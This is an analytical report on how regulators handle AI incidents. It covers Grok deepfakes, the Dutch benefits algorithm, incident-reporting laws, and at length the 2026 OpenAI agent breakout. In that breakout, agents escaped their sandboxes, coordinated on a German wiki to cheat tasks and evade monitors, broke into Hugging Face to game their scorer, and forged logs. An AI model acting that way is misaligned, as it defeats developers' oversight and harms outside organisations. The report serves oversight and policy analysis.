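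X first limited the image tool to paying subscribers, so fewer people could use it, but the fault remained. It then announced that it had blocked all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing (PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*). X changed its safeguards in January 2026, before the Commission opened its formal investigation on the 26th. The British regulator Ofcom had already started its own inquiry, and other countries were also acting, so pressure under the DSA was only part of the reason for the changes.

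The Commission could have imposed interim measures but saw no need for immediate action because X was adjusting its filters, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. That decision was defensible if the filters worked, but at 200,000 images a day, even a low failure rate would harm many people. The Commission could have required X to measure that rate.

The European Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it submitted a risk assessment before launching the features (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The investigation covers more than whether individual images were illegal. It gets closer to the cause than the Irish training case did, because it concerns the product's design and the decision to release it.

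The evidence suggests that X's annual risk assessments were inadequate. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X could argue that Grok is a separate service, but Vergnolle concludes that the reports should have covered Grok because of its legal and technical links to X.

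The Commission has moved slowly. It had asked X about Grok in September 2025, including antisemitic posts from that summer, according to IT-Online. On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the investigation opened, Vergnolle was still waiting for its outcome. X must keep its internal records on Grok until at least the end of 2026 (Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026)), so the Commission may soon need to extend that date.

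An older DSA case gives an idea of the likely pace. The Commission opened it in December 2023 and fined X €120 million two years later for violations including misleading blue checkmarks. In July 2026, it accepted X's plan to correct the violations (Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026)). According to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026), X is asking the EU's General Court, with US government support, to annul the decision to fine it.

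Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed its new ban on AI systems that undress people in images or should instead have enforced the Digital Services Act more vigorously. One practical advantage of the ban is that an authority can test in an afternoon whether a system produces such images, while judging a platform's whole approach to risk takes months.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications to check. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new one a risk score. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores by hand, without being told why they had scored highly. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

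Officials, not the model, ordered parents to repay money. They read the law so harshly that a family could lose its benefit for the whole year over a missing signature or a small unpaid fee. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. Other families came under suspicion through fraud investigations that did not start with the model. In all, tens of thousands of parents were harmed, many of them from immigrant families.

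Parents complained for years. The Dutch national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of a group of families in 2017, and journalists then exposed much more. In July 2020, seven years after the model came into use, the data protection authority reported that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned in January 2021.

The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 over its use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The fines only moved money within the state. The compensation scheme, which pays recognised victims at least €30,000 each, helped the families far more, though many waited years for a decision.

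An early order to stop using nationality would have removed one cause of the discrimination, but it would not have changed the repayment rule, which caused much of the financial damage. The parents had no easy way to learn that a model was involved, because the Dutch register of government algorithms did not yet exist.

### When the harm is in the answer

Critics of the ChatGPT order objected first to its speed. In an online discussion that April, quoted in Benedetto (2023), Carlo Blengino complained that the president had acted alone without explaining why the matter was too urgent for the board. The board's confirmation nine days after the order, once it had met OpenAI, partly answers this complaint but does not explain the urgency.

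A more lasting criticism is that data protection orders can leave harmful behaviour unaddressed. The Garante's nine conditions for OpenAI required no testing of ChatGPT's answers. A chatbot could have met all nine and still encouraged a 15-year-old who had a parent's permission to use it to hurt himself.

In its orders, the Garante appears to answer that data protection law covers some of this behaviour. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so the Garante treated false statements about people as a violation. It also treated unsuitable answers to children as a reason to require age checks. Il Foglio similarly argued that the order had reminded the public that Europe already regulated AI through data protection law.

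Data protection law works well for a sexual image of a real person, which is personal data, and for a model that uses nationality to select people for checks. It works less well for a wrong drug dose, which need not involve a false statement about anybody. Even when ChatGPT made false statements about people, the Garante let it return while OpenAI was still looking for a way to correct them, and the fine was not for inaccuracy.

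## What must developers of general-purpose models report, and how fast?

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, whereas data protection authorities often learn about a faulty chatbot from the press. The reporting duty already applies, unlike most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. California has had a comparable law since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

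### Article 55 and the code of practice

The EU duty covers models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55(1)(c), in the text from Osborne Clarke, requires providers to track and document serious incidents and to report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

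The Act does not define "undue delay" for these models, but the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does, and the Commission accepts the code as one way of complying. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the deadlines in the code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which start when the provider learns that its model was involved in an incident.

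| What happened | Latest time for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

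The five-day category appears to go further than the Act. None of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident is a security breach, and the theft of a model's weights does not injure anyone by itself. A provider that has not signed the code could argue that it need not report such a theft. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. Providers that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply with the Act in some other adequate way.

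The first report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It also describes the provider's response and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. If the provider doesn't yet know something, it must record that.

The provider must then send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must add an analysis of the root cause, including the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. It must also mention related patterns from the provider's monitoring, such as near misses. If a fault took a year to resolve, the full analysis could arrive 14 months after the incident, though the updates might contain parts of it.

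A model's developer often cannot see what happens inside another company's product. The code therefore requires signatories to watch press reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a clear way to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. It states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to send one. According to act legal, the template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

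### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and it acts through the AI Office. The main powers are:

- **Information (Article 91).** The Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and answer questions.
- **Evaluation (Article 92).** The AI Office can test a model if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can also appoint independent experts to do so.
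- **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Fines (Article 101).** A provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, or fails to comply with one of these requests, can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

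More detailed rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can get the same access as the provider's own employees to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs of the evaluators' work, so that the provider can't study the tests and prepare the model for them.

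In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

A clause in Article 93 allows the Commission to ask providers for measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to report incidents. Read literally, the clause would not let the Commission make a provider file a missing incident report. The Commission would have to request the information under Article 91 or fine the provider for breaking Article 55.

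Other people can alert the Office to an incident that a provider has not reported. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build products on others' models. A panel of 60 independent experts can also send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model.

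### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the safety questions the Commission sent to AI developers. The questions cover how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the companies. Over 30 companies also received questions about copyright. A company that does not answer gets a second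 request and then risks a fine.

These questions mostly concern how companies prevent and detect incidents. In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, for instance on computing power and test results. The Commission's new access rules would let it check much of this if it has enough people who can run the tests.

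### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier" models, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold, and the total includes later rounds of training. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
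2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model contributes to it in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

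The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The state's public records law does not apply to the reports. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary, but only with anonymised and combined information, so other developers may learn that a type of failure happened but not how to look for it.

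SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must regularly send the office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of its revenue. The EU's maximum fine is at least 15 times higher as a share of revenue.

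### New York and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it much closer to SB 53.

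New York's and California's laws now share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The biggest difference in reporting is the deadline. Developers have 72 hours to disclose an incident in New York and 15 days in California, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. A company covered by both laws will probably have to meet the shorter deadline for both states.

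Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They need to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can report incidents too. The attorney general can enforce the law, but people harmed cannot sue under it (IRMI). The department can write more detailed rules, which may matter more than the brief statute.

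No known federal law requires developers to report incidents of this kind or overrides the two state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies must still follow both state laws unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

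### What China requires

China has no known binding law that requires developers of the most capable models to report dangerous behaviour as such. Two general duties cover some cases. Providers of generative AI must report illegal content, and network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours.

Chinese guidance and company commitments go further than the law. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, treats loss of control as a risk to prepare for. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk management framework for frontier models in July 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments. None of these documents is a law, so a company would not be fined for ignoring one.

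Chinese lawyers are watching the foreign rules. In *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), Zhang Ying advises Chinese developers to monitor models' reasoning during training and tests, isolate test networks with two layers of protection, and prepare to report security incidents. Zhang presents these steps as a way to act before regulation requires it.

### The four regimes compared

| | EU: Article 55 and the code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | China: cybersecurity measures |
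|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious harm; under the code, also a serious cybersecurity breach | Injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception | Critical safety incident, apparently much as in California | Harm to networks or data above set thresholds |
| Clock | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 1 to 4 hours |
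| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority if danger is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Provincial CAC office, or the sector's regulator and the police |
| Near misses | Only as part of a report on a serious incident | Only dangerous deception | Apparently as in California | No |
| Internal use | Disputed for unreleased models | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it causes a qualifying incident |
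| Publication of reports | Not required | Anonymised annual summary | Annual reports by the new office | Not required |

### A model that disobeys but does no damage

Suppose a developer tells an AI agent to stay inside a closed test environment. The agent finds a way onto the internet, reads one public web page and resumes its task. Engineers discover the connection in the logs the next day. Other developers would benefit from knowing about this, because their own agents might be able to do the same.

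The developer would probably not have to report it anywhere. In the EU, nobody has suffered one of the four harms, and reading a web page does not seem to be a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Office might learn of it later if the developer had to report a serious incident that seemed connected to it. China's measures would not apply because it did not harm any network or data.

In California, a developer has nothing to report if the agent left an accurate log of what it did. If the agent altered the log to mislead its developer, the deception clause could apply, but only if the behaviour also showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge that risk, and has an interest in deciding that it was small.

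New York's original bill might have covered even the honest agent. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a reportable incident, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law appears to have dropped this clause. There was a case for narrowing it, since agents do small things that nobody asked for all the time, and thousands of trivial reports could bury the serious ones. A short monthly summary of such events would have avoided this problem and kept the information.

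The EU's position would be even less certain if the agent's model had not yet been released, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Zhang sees this as a structural gap, since the models that escaped in 2026 were in internal tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have raised the same doubt about the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

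The Commission could rely on Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who suggest that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is stronger for a new version of a model already on sale than for a separate model that the company never intends to release.

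Now suppose the agent breaks into another company's server and causes $20 million of damage, without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone. Under the EU code, the developer would probably have to report this within five days, if the Act covers the model. The damage is far below California's $1 billion threshold, so on a literal reading the developer would not have to report it there.

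## How did regulators respond to the OpenAI agent incidents of 2026?

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing got into outside websites and computers without permission. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Without instructions from any person, one group of agents turned a little-used German wiki into a message board, and another broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets.

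The table gives the main dates. Its entries on the wiki activity are based on a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, and the dates of the break-in come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| | German wiki | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agents active | 24 May to 22 June, and 1 to 2 July | 11 to 13 July |
| Who noticed first | The wiki's moderator, on 2 June | Hugging Face, by 16 July |
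| When OpenAI's staff knew | Possibly by 22 June | 20 July, after earlier warnings |
| When OpenAI's leaders knew | Weeks before September, according to Reuters' sources | During the response that began on 19 July |
| Report to the EU's AI Office | Accounts conflict | Yes |
| Who told the public | Outside researchers and Reuters, on 4 September | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |

### The warnings inside OpenAI

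OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that are supposed to keep them away from the internet and from each other. The agents could install software from a shared internal store. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the store, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes there and added their own. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw that agents were leaving notes and reaching the internet.

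On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test and saw that they were using the store as a message board. But the on-call team advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the store, and staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff shut the store down, replaced it and fixed the flaw, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

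According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. On 8 July the agents rebuilt it by a different method and regained internet access. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that patching one flaw is no longer enough, because a system may return to the same behaviour in another way. Waymo's school-bus recall had a similar weakness.

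### The break-in at Hugging Face

Over three days in July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained passwords for several internal systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was. It wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", as quoted by Cyber Daily.

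OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's internal systems. They found Hugging Face passwords in the agents' files, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. OpenAI told the public a day later. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to be sure that its agents were connected to it.

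OpenAI's second correction went much further than its first. The company stopped the test, cut the research sandboxes off from the internet and rebuilt the affected systems. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of unreleased models behind most of the attack. On 29 July, however, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which it had apparently lost track of.

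### The wiki that outsiders found

DseWiki is a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents used it to share ways to cheat on tasks OpenAI had set them and to hide from human monitors. The moderator removed the first posts as spam. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup pages with names beginning with Z.

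The activity stopped on 22 June, soon after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The researchers who later studied the site take the timing as evidence that staff found the agents and shut them down. If so, someone at OpenAI closed one message board five days before the on-call team saw another and let the test continue. OpenAI did not say when it learned of the wiki.

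Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits in late August while searching the web for stray agents. Reuters published their findings on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter. The article cites two people who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face affair. Four people said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one and said the two events were unrelated.

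In a July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) had written that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the break-in. That could be true even if the company already knew about the wiki, because nobody has shown serious damage there. When disclosure is voluntary, the company decides how serious an incident must be to report, and outsiders can't see the incidents it leaves out.

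Volunteers soon found more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). On 11 September researchers alleged that in May OpenAI's agents had also tried to exploit a flaw in RubyGems, a public software registry. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation.

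### What METR could examine

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

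Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

OpenAI's figures support this account. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Other developers can apply this finding by removing impossible tasks from their tests or giving agents an acceptable way to give up.

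The investigation was narrow. OpenAI set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, and METR looked mostly at the final week. The investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned corrections. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, although METR indicated where it considered the missing information important. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis.

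METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some judgement calls in the writing and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". METR has since called for deeper independent investigations, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedies work, according to The Decoder. It thinks these could take weeks or months.

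### Four months of questions from Brussels

The European Commission's first public comments were general. On 31 July, senior officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The Commission gained its enforcement powers two days later, when the unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

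On 7 September, after the Reuters story, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier announced that OpenAI had sent an incident report. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) adds that the Commission was investigating the wiki incident. Nolan and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describe the report as being about the wiki. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in and not the wiki incident.

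These accounts conflict, and Regnier's quoted remarks do not show which is right because they do not specify which incident the report concerned. Regnier may have meant the report on Hugging Face. The Commission also refused to say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI sent it "without undue delay", as the AI Act requires. A Commission spokesperson did confirm to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems.

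The Commission soon sharpened its language. On 11 September Regnier told journalists it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, had both voluntarily handed over documents before the October requests. Constantin reports that the AI Office found these documents insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

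In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal proceedings could open that month (Stanciuc), about 20 weeks after OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents. OpenAI had locked away the main model before the Commission could have ordered it to, so the delay did not leave that model running. But the Commission still had to check that the correction was adequate, and 20 weeks is a long time to wait for that check while the company trains new models.

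### Did OpenAI have to report?

Legal writers disagree about whether the AI Act required a report on the Hugging Face break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it did, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. Küsters thinks the break-in probably fell outside the reporting duty, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and the duty applies to providers of models already on the market.

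The exemption applies to most of the attack, because the model that did the most damage was a research prototype that OpenAI was testing internally and never intended to release. The Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but it uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in the laboratory.

The exemption for models that have not yet reached the market can hardly cover the rest of the attack, which involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was already on sale, although OpenAI was testing it with fewer safeguards than customers get. Agents running on Sol executed code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data into a public data set.

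The break-in also has to qualify as a serious incident. It injured nobody, so the best argument under the Act is that it seriously harmed property, which depends on how one values compromised servers and stolen code. The case is easier to make under the EU's code of practice, which also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and which OpenAI has signed in full.

Bastians and Herbosch therefore seem to me more persuasive about this event, mainly because Sol was involved. If the prototype had acted alone, the exemption would have been much harder to overcome, regardless of the damage. act legal reads the code's reporting duties as covering a model's entire lifecycle, which may help with a model that is on its way to release but helps less with one that the developer will never sell.

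The wiki incident is a weaker case because the agents stole nothing, and the clearest effect was that a volunteer had to spend time deleting pages. The Next Web could not identify any deadline that clearly applied when a model misbehaves without causing concrete harm. Yet a report on the wiki would have been more useful than the one on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had sent it when the activity stopped in June, officials and other companies could have known almost three weeks before the break-in that its agents were coordinating on outside websites. The AI Office could not yet have ordered anything, but it could have asked whether the tests were safe to continue.

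### Letters and a lawsuit in the United States

After the break-in, two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. Casar also objected to the limited scope of METR's investigation. Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won the House of Representatives. They won both chambers in November, so OpenAI may have to answer the question under oath.

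Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. He is probably right about the wiki. It is less clear that he is right about the break-in, because California's SB 53 has a clause on models that deceive their developers. METR found that agents had researched how to forge records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small forgeries.

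SB 53 makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but this test was designed to measure hacking skill. OpenAI could still argue that the forgeries did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, though that would be hard to reconcile with its description of the incident as a "warning shot" for the world. The public may never learn whether OpenAI sent California a report, because the state's public records law does not apply to such reports.

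California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The suit could uncover evidence that METR was not allowed to examine. For example, a court can order OpenAI to hand over messages about the decision to continue the test on 27 June, or about what its leaders knew when they described the break-in to the public.

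China's cybersecurity measures would have handled a similar break-in differently because they focus on the damaged network. A Chinese platform in Hugging Face's position would have had to report the break-in within hours if its losses met a threshold. The developer of the agents would have had to report only serious damage to its own systems, even though only it could correct the model.

### Where the handling broke down

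OpenAI's worst failure was in triage. Its monitoring tools raised alerts before the break-in, but the people who investigated them treated what they found as a software fault, when it was also evidence that a model was evading its controls. The team that saw the message board in May and the team that handled the July outage apparently did not combine what they knew.

Better detection would still have helped. Küsters notes that the first useful clues came from the infrastructure rather than from monitoring the agents' reasoning, even though some agents had written that their actions were probably unauthorised. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but it had left them off to measure what the models could do. A company can switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse to hack and still keep a monitor that alerts staff when the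 model leaves the test environment.

The companies did well at sharing what they had learned about the break-in. Hugging Face published a 23-page account, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI's report gives dates, causes and several of the company's mistakes. Engineers can learn more from these documents than from almost any of the recall files and enforcement notices on other AI systems. But no authority had ordered the companies to publish them, and OpenAI published nothing comparable about the wiki before outsiders exposed it. On 16 September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment faster and disclosed several more cases.

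The wiki's moderator had the evidence three months before the public did. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, but they looked like spam to a volunteer clearing up a quiet website. A well-known public address for reporting suspicious agents, with staff who could match reports to a developer's logs, might have led to the wiki's discovery in June.

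## Can a general-purpose model be recalled?

OpenAI could shut down the models behind the Hugging Face break-in because it ran them on its own computers. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to recall a general-purpose model, but a provider can only recall copies that it controls. A provider that hosts its model can change or stop it for everyone at once, though stopping it may break other companies' products that use it. People who have downloaded a model's weights can keep running it whatever the provider does.

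### Options for a model that the developer hosts

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed a scheme, borrowed from cybersecurity, for dealing with a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. Researchers had published very little on the subject before then. The proposed options range from banning individual users to destroying the model. The table arranges the main ones by how much they take away from users. The paper does not list returning to an earlier version as a separate option, but discusses it under shutdown.

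| Correction | What the developer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Added filter | Blocks dangerous outputs, such as malware or the genetic code of a virus | The model can still produce them if someone gets past the filter |
| Removal of a tool or function | Stops the model from browsing the web, using other software or setting itself new tasks | Harmless products that need the function lose it too |
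| Limits on users | Bans some users, caps the number of prompts per hour or serves only approved customers | Does not help if ordinary use is harmful |
| Return to an earlier version | Replaces the faulty model with the one before it | The earlier version may have the same fault |
| Shutdown | Withdraws the model, and earlier versions if necessary | Every product that depends on the model may stop working |

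A company can combine these measures. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a developer raises its cap on prompts per hour, so agents can now run without long pauses. Some people use them to destabilise a small country's government, and other agents steal trade secrets about computer chips. The developer restores the cap for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It then spends several months identifying the culprits and adding safeguards before raising the cap again.

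*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) keeps the same list but stresses that a company also needs continuous logging and thresholds for acting. If OpenAI had set a threshold in advance, its on-call team would have had less discretion to let the agents' test continue in June 2026. But thresholds also create work. Sidhu and colleagues warn that staff have to check large numbers of alerts, and that this work may increase as AI systems grow.

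### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update had made the chatbot sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting the flattery.

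The update did well in the standard behaviour tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new version, as one would expect when a chatbot flatters them. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back before paying subscribers, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive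 Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025). Some people therefore used the faulty model for about five days, even though OpenAI controlled every part of the service.

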